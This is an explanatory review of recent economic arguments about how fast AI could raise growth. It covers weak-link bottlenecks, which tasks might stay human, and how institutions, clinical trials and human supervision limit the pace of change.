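*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. AI researchers and chief executives expect large effects on growth within decades or even years. By contrast, an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper projected output only 4 percent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100.

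The dispute is partly about timing. Jones accepts that AI may one day do all the cognitive tasks people can do, and robots all the physical ones. He considers faster growth distinctly possible but argues that weak links delay the large gains. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's response to a talk by Jones, calls much of the talk sensible but predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, on the grounds that automation will arrive earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The post gives Jones's fastest path as 13 percent by 2040, higher than the 9.6 percent in the March paper.

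If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, the human part would halve in about 40 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4 percent, it would halve in 17. Both rates rise during the simulations, but their starting values come from a period when no machine could do the general work of an office employee. Someone who expects 30 percent growth by 2040 probably has to believe that the human part will soon halve every few years. There is no example of that in past automation, but past automation is also a weak guide to a technology that learns new tasks as quickly as recent AI has.

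In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) argues that human labor limits output only during a transition. The paper models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. It separates bottleneck work, which growth cannot do without, from supplementary work, which it can. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. From then on, output grows in line with computing power.

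Unlike Jones and Tonetti's, this end state doesn't require complete automation. With their elasticity, if people keep any set of tasks forever, growth is eventually limited to the rate at which people improve. Their examples of work that may stay human for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sports. Professional sport looks supplementary, since the rest of the economy can grow without more of it, but rewiring buildings looks like a bottleneck. A model with one elasticity for every task cannot represent this difference, and much of the long-run disagreement is about which kind of work people would be left with.

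Even if machines could do every task, output would still be capped if people had to supervise them, as in the AI-led research at Anthropic. Restrepo's result concerns what computing power can do, and a society could keep the cap by requiring human approval long after it stopped being technically necessary.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that changes in laws, habits and organizations will set the pace of change from AI more than progress in the technology will. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and regard AI as transformative. In their view, people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle ignore these limits, while people who treat existing institutions as fixed use the limits to block useful change. They mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer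 than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, as one early test is weak evidence of how next year's agents will perform. If the chasm lasts, people will have to keep checking the open-ended work.

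Unlike many economists who write about bottlenecks, Kapoor and colleagues treat each one as something to work on. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials, instant discovery would cut the total to six years, a speedup of 1.7. If better methods, such as simulated testing, and reformed rules also halved the trial time, the total would fall to three years, a speedup of 3.3. Kapoor and colleagues want research on how far trials can safely be shortened, which can't be learned from faster AI or a more accurate estimate of the elasticity.
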